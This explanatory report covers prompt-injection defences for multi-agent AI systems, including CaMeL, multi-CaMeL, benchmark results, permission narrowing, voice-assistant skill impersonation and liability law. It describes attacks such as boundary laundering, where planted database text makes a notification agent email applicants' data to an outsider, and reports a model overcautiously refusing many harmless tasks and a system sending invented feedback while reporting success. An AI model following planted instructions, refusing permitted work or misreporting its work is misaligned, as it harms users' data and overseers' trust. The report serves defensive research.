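1. A language model called the planner reads the customer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which searches for flights, picks out the cheapest fare and its conditions, and emails them to the customer.
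2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the airlines' listings under a name that the program can use, but the planner never sees the listings themselves.
3. When the program has to make sense of free text, such as a fare note about luggage, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as "one cabin bag".
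4. The interpreter tracks which sources each value came from. Before each tool call, it checks this record against the operator's security policies, which might allow booking details to go only to the customer's own address. If a call breaks a policy, the interpreter can block it or ask the user to confirm, according to TechSpot.

If a fare note contains an instruction to send the customer's passport number to a stranger, the planner can't follow it because it never receives the note. The note might still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong value.

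### Control-flow integrity

The main guarantee here is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools a system calls and in what order, given the results of earlier calls. A system has control-flow integrity if it keeps to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. For one agent, this can be written as

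plan = *f*(*u*, *e*)

calls = *g*(plan, *d*),

where *u* is the user's request, *e* is the trusted description of the tools and *d* is the untrusted data that the tools return.

The data can still affect the calls, because a plan can have branches. For example, a program might book a fare under €100 but ask the customer about a more expensive one. An airline's listing can determine which of these happens but can't add a third possibility.

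Attackers can exploit the branches already in an agent's plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and studies it in agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Closing cookie notices was a legitimate step in such an agent's plan, so a fake notice inside an advert could get the agent to click through to an attacker's website.

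### Three protected agents and an unprotected boundary

Peters-Gill and colleagues asked whether the guarantee still holds in a hierarchical agent-as-tool system, a tree of agents in which each called agent treats its caller as its user.

One multi-agent system had an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. All three agents ran CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both of CaMeL's models and no extra security policies. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained planted instructions to send the applicants' data to an outside email address.

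Neither the database agent's planner nor the orchestrator's received the planted text, so each wrote the same program it would have written without it. The orchestrator's program then put the summary, including the planted text, into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it. The notification agent treated the whole sentence as its user's request, so its planner took the planted text as a trusted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the outsider.

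Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Each agent followed a plan based on the input it had received as trusted. But the orchestrator's message *m* to the notification agent depended on the untrusted data *d*, so the notification agent's plan, *f*(*m*, *e*), depended on *d* too. The hotel owner's demand for advance payment could reach the payment agent's planner in the same way.

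Protecting each component separately stops attacks that need to take over the agent that first reads the planted text. For example, the attack in OMNI-LEAK needed the database agent to open a private table, and the planted text can't make a planner add that step if the planner never reads it. But the counterexample supports the argument in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) that developers should secure the system as a whole.

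### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that if a hierarchical system has more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, the system lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

The proof needs an "expressivity assumption", which has two parts:

- **Reporting:** for any tool an agent has, some request makes the agent call that tool and return the result.
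- **Chaining:** for any two tools an agent has, and any input to the first, some request makes the agent call the first with that input and then send the second something that depends on the result. A sub-agent counts as a tool here, and the two tools can be the same.

Because the system is a tree with at least two agents, any agent that has a tool with untrusted output also has a sub-agent below it or a caller above it.

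If an agent has a sub-agent, chaining means that some request makes the agent call a tool and then give the sub-agent an instruction that depends on the tool's result. In the travel assistant, the orchestrator might look up a fare and ask the payment agent to pay in the way the fare note specifies, so the payment agent's plan would depend on text from an airline.

If the agent using the tool has a caller, reporting means that some request makes the agent return the tool's result to that caller. Chaining means the caller can be asked to make this request and then call the same agent again with an instruction that depends on the reply. For example, a customer might ask for hotels near the river and then for more about whichever one sounds quietest. The hotel agent's second plan then depends on text from the hotel listings, so even a system with one sub-agent is exposed.

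The assumption excludes systems that are too rigid for this to happen. If the orchestrator could send only requests that a developer had written in advance, a hotel listing could influence which request it sent but could not add words to it. Control-flow integrity allows that influence. But developers usually choose an orchestrator because they can't foresee every request.

The claim is about what can be guaranteed, not how often attacks succeed. Untrusted text can reach a planner under at least one request, but the planner might still ignore it. Both travel examples are ordinary requests, though, so the problem isn't only theoretical.

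### Two channels between agents

Multi-CaMeL replaces the single message between agents with two channels. The instruction channel carries the text that the receiving agent's planner reads. The data channel carries named values, which the planner can refer to but can't read. The receiving agent's program fetches the values when it runs.

The orchestrator could instruct the payment agent to "charge the given price for the given hotel" and send the price and the hotel's name as data. If a hotel owner hid an instruction in the name, the payment agent's planner would not receive it.

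The interpreter enforces two rules:

- An instruction to another agent must not depend on any tool's output. Replies from sub-agents count as tool outputs.
- Values keep their record of provenance when they pass from one agent to another.

The rule on instructions is enough to restore control-flow integrity. The orchestrator's plan, including each instruction in it, depends only on trusted information, so each sub-agent's plan does too, and so on down the tree. The impossibility proof no longer applies because it requires one agent to give another an instruction that depends on a tool's output. The provenance rule lets operators apply security policies across the whole system, such as a ban on sending private data to unapproved addresses.

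Both rules rely on the interpreter tracking every dependency. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's interpreter misses some. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so the interpreter doesn't record that the variable depends on the balance, but anyone who sees "yes" can tell that the balance is high. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so their current software may not always enforce the rule on instructions.

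### Attack results

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the protocol on MultiAgentDojo, their adaptation of a single-agent benchmark called AgentDojo. It has 97 harmless tasks and 35 attack goals, divided among office work, banking, Slack and travel. The researchers shared out the tools in each setting among two to four sub-agents and added an orchestrator. Pairing every task with every attack goal in its setting gives

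40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949

attacked runs for each model and defence. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

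Securing each component separately achieved nearly all of the reduction in successful attacks. About nine of 4,745 runs (0.2%) still ended in a successful attack, all involving boundary laundering. Multi-CaMeL stopped these attacks too, but the benchmark doesn't establish how common they would be elsewhere.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, account for most of the average attack success rate without CaMeL. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 949 runs without CaMeL, though its true success rate on this benchmark could still be as high as about 0.4%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed.

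A public competition gives some reason to take the warning seriously. In the competition, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. An attack counted as a success only if it also left no sign of itself in the final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The competition included models from the GPT-5 family but not GPT-5.5.

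### The cost in completed tasks

The defences made the systems worse at harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this on MultiAgentDojo and on AssetOpsBench, which tests an orchestrator and four sub-agents on industrial maintenance work. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks completed with no CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent and with multi-CaMeL, in that order.

| Model | MultiAgentDojo (97 tasks) | AssetOpsBench (112 tasks) |
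|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1, 53.6, 52.6 | 88.4, 67.0, 67.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6, 73.2, 66.0 | 87.5, 82.1, 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4, 38.1, 24.7 | 81.2, 64.3, 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3, 42.3, 26.8 | 75.9, 55.4, 50.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8, 13.4, 7.2 | 64.3, 20.5, 26.8 |

Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional loss in task completion from using multi-CaMeL instead of separate protection as modest. That is fair for AssetOpsBench, where the additional loss averaged 3.2 percentage points. On MultiAgentDojo, however, it averaged 8.7 points, and GPT-4.1 completed only a quarter of its tasks with multi-CaMeL. The total loss was generally smaller for stronger models, but GPT-5.5 still lost about 21 points on MultiAgentDojo.

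Claude Fable 5's results are harder to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suggest that it recognised features of a prompt-injection benchmark and became overcautious. On the other 45 tasks, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4% with multi-CaMeL.

But Fable 5 can't have refused all 52 tasks without CaMeL, because it completed 67 of the 97 tasks in that setting. The percentages imply that it completed 26 of the 52 tasks counted as refusals without CaMeL, and 13 with multi-CaMeL. If the defence prompted some of the refusals, excluding those tasks understates how much it reduces task completion.

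Most failures under both forms of CaMeL came from writing the plan too early. An ordinary agent can read a result and then call another tool if it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do this only if its plan already allowed for the extra call.

These figures also come from tests without security policies, which CaMeL needs to control where data goes. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with the policies turned on, so a fully protected multi-agent system could complete considerably fewer tasks than in these tests.

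### Agents built by other companies

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee assumes that every agent runs the protocol. The travel company can install it in its own orchestrator, but the booking firm and the bank would have to install it in their agents.

If only the booking firm declined, the travel company would keep some of the protection. Its orchestrator would still treat the hotel agent's reply as data, so the reply could not add steps to the orchestrator's plan or become part of an instruction to the payment agent. But a hostile hotel listing could still take over the hotel agent and make it misuse its tools or any customer details it holds.

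The problem would be worse if the bank's agent accepted only a single text message. The orchestrator would have to put the price in that message, and the interpreter would block it because the price came from a tool. The travel company would then have to give up the payment or allow an exception, which would let tool data cross the boundary again.

A contract could require the co-developed payment agent to use the protocol, but the travel company couldn't easily check from outside that the bank was running it. *CONTINUITY* (2026) proposes signed receipts that record a message's security information before and after each part of a system handles it, so that a later check can detect whether any of that information was lost. The receipts would help trace a mistake, but the travel company would still have to decide which signers to trust.

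The two rules also differ in whether they depend on an outside firm's honesty. The orchestrator can keep the hotel agent's words out of its instructions whatever the booking firm does. But if the firm labels a hotel owner's text as its own verified data, a policy that trusts the firm's data may let the text through.

Tool descriptions are another weak point. Planners read them directly, and the definition of control-flow integrity treats them as trusted, but an outside builder may write them, as in Invariant Labs' hostile WhatsApp test. CaMeL needs longer descriptions than usual because the planner must know each tool's output format before calling it. Peters-Gill and colleagues added these details themselves. An operator who connects an outside component would need to write its description or review it carefully for the guarantee to offer much protection.

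The guarantee is also limited to trees of agents that communicate through calls and replies. It doesn't cover agents that share files or memory, because one agent can then leave text for another without calling it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also tracks the provenance of shared files. In a small test, the system stopped all 12 multi-step attacks, while a policy applied to each step separately missed four.

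### Wrong answers from a protected system

In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' own examples, a protected system produced a misleading result. The user asked it to visit two people's websites and send each person feedback. The planner had to write its program before seeing either site, and it included the feedback in that program. The feedback praised the first site's "clean design" and informative content, and the second site's engaging posts. Apart from the planted attack, the first site's only text was a line identifying its owner and an email address.

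The system ignored the attack, sent the invented praise and told the user it had visited the sites and sent feedback. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed. The planner could have had the quarantined model write feedback from the sites' actual text, but the protocol didn't require it.

They also found cases in which a sub-agent couldn't get the requested data and returned something similar, such as data for a different period. The orchestrator's program, written before the reply arrived, could continue without detecting the substitution. In the travel assistant, the hotel agent might find no rooms for 12 May and return rooms for 13 May, which the orchestrator could present as what the customer asked for.

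Peters-Gill and colleagues excluded 29 of AssetOpsBench's 141 tasks because the data the tasks needed didn't exist. Excluding them makes sense when measuring completed work, but those tasks would also have directly tested whether a system reports that data is missing.

The €110 hotel would also be missing under multi-CaMeL. The hotel agent could return the other two hotels through the data channel with accurate provenance, and the orchestrator would report them. A false statement that the €110 hotel was full could also make the plan follow one of its existing branches.

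Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the agent's final output, so an instruction hidden in a document could reappear in a summary and mislead the reader. They recommend scanning replies for suspicious links, commands and contradictions with the task. Such a scan could catch a repeated instruction, but it wouldn't show that a hotel had been left out of the reply.

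A stronger guarantee about information flow wouldn't solve this either. Garby and colleagues prove a form of noninterference, meaning that changes to untrusted data can't affect the results the guarantee protects. A hotel recommendation can't be protected this way, because it should change when the available hotels change.

### Permissions that only narrow

Operators can also limit the damage a misled agent can do by ensuring that permissions only narrow at each delegation. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express the rule for tools and budgets as

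tools for the call = caller's tools ∩ called agent's tools

budget for the call = min(caller's remaining budget, called agent's budget).

The called agent can use only tools that both it and the calling agent are allowed to use, and can spend no more than the smaller of the two agents' budgets. If either agent needs a person's approval for an action, the call needs it too.

Narrowing permissions to the task could have stopped the theft in the three-agent test. If the orchestrator had held permission only to send Slack messages for that task, the notification agent could not have sent the email, even with a hijacked plan. But a stranger on Slack could still have received the data unless the permission also named the intended recipient. An operator could reasonably combine narrower permissions with Multi-CaMeL, which keeps the planted text away from the planner, because they limit what the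 agent can do if the text gets through.

Tripathi and colleagues' system blocked, redirected or asked for approval of 94.8% of 842 unsafe actions, compared with 67.1% for ordinary user roles and lists of permitted tools. An agent ran under weaker security settings than its caller in 31 of 188 cases with those ordinary controls and in none with the new system. The share of tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. The researchers designed the workload themselves and report no margins of error, so the results are better evidence that the rule works as intended than that it would withstand a determined attacker.

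The system also depends on accurate descriptions of tools and data. Tripathi and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(context is wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed | context is right).

Their rule addresses only the last term. The builder of a third-party component may supply much of the context, including the description of what a tool does.

Taking the rule literally would also block payments in the travel assistant. The orchestrator's only tool of its own is the flight search, so it shares no tools with the payment agent, and the payment agent couldn't charge anyone. To fix this, the travel company would have to give the orchestrator permission to make payments, even though it may have used a separate payment agent partly to avoid doing so.

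*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies the narrowing rule to more than tools and budgets. Each grant specifies a purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the output may go and how many further delegations it permits. An agent can pass on only part of what its own grant allows, so the orchestrator's grant would still have to cover payments.

Software to enforce such limits already exists. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes digital tokens called Macaroons and Biscuit, whose permissions any holder can narrow but nobody can widen. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation can't increase authority if every step is checked by a program the agents can't bypass. It also cites a test over A2A that checked 5,400 generated delegation chains, which took about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

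The destinations in a *DelegateGuard* grant can include the reply to the user, so the travel company could stop the hotel agent from writing directly to the customer while still letting it report to the orchestrator. But the grant would not determine which hotels the agent includes in that report.

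## Can users tell which component wrote an answer, and who is responsible for it?

Studies of voice assistants from 2018 and 2019 suggest that users often can't tell which company wrote what an assistant tells them. Chat applications can now show a component's own output in a labeled frame, but the label and frame are easily lost when an orchestrator rewrites the text. A company can be responsible for an answer even if the user doesn't know who wrote it. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for a false statement by its chatbot. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an answer that several companies' agents produced together.

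### Skills that passed for something else

The voice assistants in Amazon's and Google's smart speakers, Alexa and Google Assistant, let outside developers add functions years before chatbots did. Amazon called these functions skills and Google called them actions. A user opened a skill by saying its name. The developer's server then wrote the replies, and the assistant read them aloud. The skill received almost everything the user said until it closed, so opening one was in effect a handoff.

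An Alexa skill could take users meant for another skill. *Skill Squatting Attacks on Amazon Alexa* (Kumar, Paccagnella and colleagues, 2018) used 11,460 speech samples to study which words Alexa misheard. Some errors were consistent enough for an attacker to give a skill the misheard version of another skill's name and receive that skill's users.

In *Dangerous Skills*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues studied both assistants and surveyed 156 smart speaker owners. About 28% had opened a skill by accident. Around half had tried to change the volume by voice while a skill was running, and a quarter had tried to open a different skill, although neither assistant supported this. A hostile skill could respond to such a request by posing as the assistant or the other skill. It could also pretend to have closed, since 78% of the owners judged whether a skill had ended by what they heard, such as a goodbye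 or silence, rather than by the speaker's light.

The researchers also published four harmless skills on Amazon's market with names similar to that of a popular sleep-sounds skill, and a fifth with an unrelated name for comparison. Over three weeks, according to their preprint, *Understanding and Mitigating the Security Risks of Voice-Controlled Third-Party Skills* (2018), the most used imitation attracted 325 people and the comparison skill 200. Users of the imitation made about twice as many requests that it couldn't handle as users of the comparison skill (1.11 per person against 0.56) and quit immediately about ten times as often (0.61 times per person against 0.06). Many of them had probably wanted the popular skill.

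Google Assistant marked the switch to a third-party skill by announcing the skill's name, playing a short sound when it opened and closed, and speaking in a different accent from the skills. Zhang and colleagues played a recording of the announcement and sounds through a skill, and the participants in their study didn't notice the imitation. These signals failed because a skill could make all the same sounds. The light on the device might have been harder to fake, but few owners relied on it.

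### What listeners could tell apart

In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (2019), Major, Huang and colleagues asked 237 people to distinguish Amazon's own functions from skills made by other developers. At the start, 62.4% believed that Amazon had programmed everything Alexa says. The researchers then explained what third-party skills were and played clips of people talking to Alexa.

Even after this explanation, only 33.3% recognised a baseball-scores skill as a third party's, and only 3.0% recognised one that the researchers had built to sound like Alexa's parental controls. When another of the researchers' skills played a false message about a lost Wi-Fi connection, 88.6% thought it was a real system message. Some said the message made sense for such a device, and a few thought they had heard it before, which was impossible.

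Major and colleagues were surprised that frequent users did worse on some questions. For example, only 22.0% of them recognised the baseball skill. This group had just 41 people, so a gap of that size could be due to chance, but the results suggest that experience with Alexa didn't help much.

Participants did much better with a skill based on the game show *Jeopardy*, which 79.7% recognised as a third party's. Major and colleagues suggest that people recognised it because the voice changed to that of the show's host. But people may have already known that *Jeopardy* wasn't Amazon's, and the researchers had chosen the clip as an easy example. The researchers recommended separate voices, a chime or a coloured light for third-party skills, but acknowledged that Amazon's speakers already had 12 light patterns and that sounds could interrupt the conversation.

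### What the platforms changed

Amazon and Google responded mainly by blocking particular tricks. After Zhang and colleagues reported their findings in February 2018, Amazon began detecting silent recordings, which had helped skills stay open after seeming to close. Three months later, it still couldn't stop skills from imitating other skills' names.

In October 2019, the security company SRLabs (2019) showed that voice apps could still listen in on users or ask for their passwords. Amazon added further checks, while Google removed the researchers' apps and reviewed all the others, according to The Verge (2019). When SRLabs tested again that December, the attacks were still possible. HKCERT's *Alexa and Google Home devices leveraged to phish and eavesdrop on users* describes how new attacks have appeared after each round of countermeasures since 2018.

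None of these reported changes helped users tell whose words they were hearing. A developer's name in Amazon's store wouldn't have told them either. According to a study of 90,194 skills reported in The Hacker News' *ALERT* (2021), someone could publish a skill under any developer name and change its code after Amazon had approved it. *Alexa, Is Dynamic Content Safe?* (McClaran, Walker and colleagues, 2025) still found significant vulnerabilities in the material that skills load while running.

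On 13 June 2023, Google shut down third-party conversations on its assistant, according to its *Conversational Actions sunset overview*. 9to5Google reports that the company cited a lack of use, so the closure isn't evidence that Google considered the confusion impossible to fix.

### Names and frames in chat applications

An application with a screen has more ways to mark outside content. Under OpenAI's *UI guidelines*, ChatGPT puts an app's name and logo above the card that the app supplies, and developers must leave their logo out of the card. ChatGPT draws this label itself, so the app can't remove it. If the travel assistant did the same, the booking firm's name would appear above the firm's hotel cards.

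MCP Apps is the extension that lets a tool supply part of the screen. According to Model Context Protocol, it keeps each component's interface in a frame that can't access the surrounding page or that page's cookies and stored data. The booking firm's card therefore couldn't alter the orchestrator's text above it or a label the application drew outside the frame. It could still show misleading content inside the frame, including a sentence made to look like the assistant's own.

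For that reason, the application should make the edge of the frame easy to see, but its designers may prefer components to blend in. OpenAI wants each app to have an interface that "feels native to ChatGPT", and it requires apps to use the system's fonts and text colours. Model Context Protocol lets applications share their colours, fonts and border styles so that components can match them. A component can also request a visible border or none, according to mcp.directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026*. A consistent design makes a conversation easier to read, but it also makes the booking firm's card look more like the travel company's advice. Amazon faced the same choice when it gave Alexa and outside skills the same voice.

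The label also covers less than a user might assume. Below the card, ChatGPT's own model adds a short reply, which may suggest a next step. If the travel assistant did this, it might call the €135 hotel good value based only on the booking firm's description. The customer would see the firm's name above the card and could reasonably take the sentence below it as a second opinion.

No published study appears to have tested whether people notice or understand such labels in chat applications. Major and colleagues studied a speaker that gave listeners no label, so we can't use their figures to predict how well a name on a screen works. A written name should help more than a chime because it stays in view. But a customer who notices it might still assume that the travel company had checked everything in the card.

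### Why synthesis removes the marks

After a handoff or in a relay, one component supplies the whole message, so one label can be accurate. The harness knows which component sent the message and can add the name outside the text, where the component can't change it. In symbols, if *mᵢ* is the reply from component *i*, the customer reads

answer = *mᵢ*,

and the label is *i*. The label identifies the sender, though, and the sender may be quoting a hotel owner.

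In synthesis, the orchestrator writes a new text from the customer's request *u* and all the replies:

answer = *s*(*u*, *m*₁, …, *mₙ*).

Suppose the orchestrator writes, "The €135 hotel is quiet, and your flight lands early enough for dinner by the river." The price came from the booking firm, "quiet" from the hotel's owner, and the landing time from an airline. The orchestrator worked out the part about dinner. It would be wrong to name only the booking firm or only the travel company as the source of this sentence. A label that listed everyone would be accurate, but it wouldn't tell the customer that the hotel's owner was the one who called it quiet.

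The operator can restore some of the marks. If the harness stores the price as a separate value with a record of where it came from, it can display the booking firm's name beside "€135". Labelling "quiet" is harder, because the orchestrator may have paraphrased a longer description or combined two descriptions. The operator could ask the orchestrator to cite its sources, but the orchestrator is a model and might attribute a claim to the wrong component. The harness could catch some of these mistakes by checking whether the cited component returned that claim.

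No label on the text would reveal the missing €110 hotel, but the harness could add a note that the assistant had searched only one booking firm. The harness has its own record of the agents it called, so the note would not depend on the hotel agent describing its search honestly.

### Showing the agents' work

A broader approach is to show users more of what happens between their request and the answer. *Designing The Internet of Agents* (Scibelli, Gonzalez Papaux et al., 2025) proposes a framework called HAX (Human-AI-Experience), developed largely at Outshift, a part of Cisco. Its five principles are control, clarity, recovery, collaboration and traceability.

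In one example, a travel planner's booking agent reserves a hotel, and its budget agent cancels the reservation and books a cheaper hotel. A calendar agent then schedules appointments around the first hotel. Each agent has done its job, but the user gets an inconsistent plan and can't see why or undo it.

HAX links what the interface should show to what the agents are doing:

| Stage of the work | What the user should see |
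|---|---|
| Starting a task | Goals, planned actions and assumptions, with a chance to approve or change them |
| Weighing options | Reasoning, trade-offs and confidence, with a chance to correct them |
| Resolving a conflict | Disagreements, overrides and anomalies, with ways to put them right |
| Carrying out the plan | Progress and a log of decisions, with a way to check or undo earlier steps |

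In the travel assistant, the measure in the first row would show the customer that the orchestrator planned to ask only one booking firm. If a second hotel agent returned the €110 hotel, the measure in the third row would make the interface show the disagreement, instead of letting the orchestrator settle it without the customer seeing.

The second row is less dependable when an outside company built the agent. The booking firm's agent would supply its own reasoning, and could say it chose the hotels for their location and leave out the commission. The log in the last row wouldn't show the missing €110 hotel either.

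HAX also includes software that makes agents fill in structured blocks, while the developer's code controls how the blocks appear. The developer could use that code to label each block with the name of the component that wrote it. But Scibelli and colleagues plan another agent that would filter, order and adapt the other agents' output before it reaches the screen. If that agent merged two components' replies, it could remove the labels.

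Scibelli and colleagues developed the principles through interviews and field studies, and consulted more than 40 experts. That is a reasonable basis for a design, but experts on AI and interfaces may notice things that a traveller choosing a hotel on a phone would miss. Customers also shouldn't have to inspect a log before trusting a list of hotels, since the travel company could do that supervision itself.

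### The company that gives the answer

The closest legal precedent, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a single chatbot. A customer asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. It replied that the customer could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket. This was wrong, as another page on the site made clear, and Air Canada refused the refund.

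Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate, and awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

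By the same reasoning, the travel company would probably be responsible to its customer if the assistant falsely said that the €110 hotel was full. The customer dealt with the travel company and relied on its assistant, regardless of who supplied the false information. The travel company could then try to recover any compensation it paid from the booking firm under their contract.

The decision is only a modest guide. It doesn't bind courts elsewhere, or even other members of the same tribunal, and the case involved no dispute about an outside supplier. The chatbot's statement was also false. Since "I found two quiet hotels" is true, a customer who paid €25 a night too much would have to argue that the answer was misleading because of what it left out, which *Moffatt* doesn't settle.

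Putting the booking firm's name above the hotels might help the customer judge the source, but it could also help the travel company avoid paying for a mistake. The company could argue that the customer knew the information came from someone else. A court might accept that argument for a clearly separate card and reject it for a sentence in the assistant's own reply.

### European rules on suppliers and component makers

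Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies tools, services or components for it. The rule applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring, education and credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

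An assistant that finds flights and hotels would not normally be high-risk, so this rule would not require the travel company to have such an agreement with the booking firm. That could change if the payment agent began to assess customers' creditworthiness before offering them instalments. Even then, the agreement would cover compliance but not who compensates a customer.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. If a defective component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim compensation from the component's maker as well as the product's manufacturer, provided the manufacturer authorised or agreed to the component's inclusion. Where both are liable, the person can claim the full amount from either.

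The Directive would rarely help with a poor recommendation, because it covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, but not purely financial losses such as €75 overpaid on a hotel. Its introductory text also states that information is not a product. The Directive would be more relevant if a faulty update to the hotel agent destroyed the customer's stored photographs. The customer could then claim against both the travel company and the booking firm without proving that either had been careless.

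### Where co-development blurs the line

Liability for the payment agent is harder to assign because both companies helped design it. Under the Directive, a component maker can avoid liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the product manufacturer's instructions. The bank might say that it followed the travel company's instructions. The travel company could reply that they wrote the specification together, or that the defect appeared only after the bank replaced the model.

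Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between organisations' agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Suppose the orchestrator resends a payment request when it gets no reply, and the payment agent treats every request as a new purchase. If a brief network fault blocks the reply, the customer pays twice. Both agents have worked as their developers intended, and the mistake is in a specification that both companies approved.

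From a label such as "Payment by" followed by the bank's name, the customer would learn who ran the agent, but not who wrote the rule that caused the second charge. To find that out, the companies would need the agreed specification, the version of each agent that was running and a log of the messages between them. An operator can require its partner to keep these records, and the contract can set out which company refunds the customer first. Without such terms, the customer may have to wait while the two companies argue. No court has ruled on a multi-agent system, so the companies would have no direct precedent for how to divide the cost.
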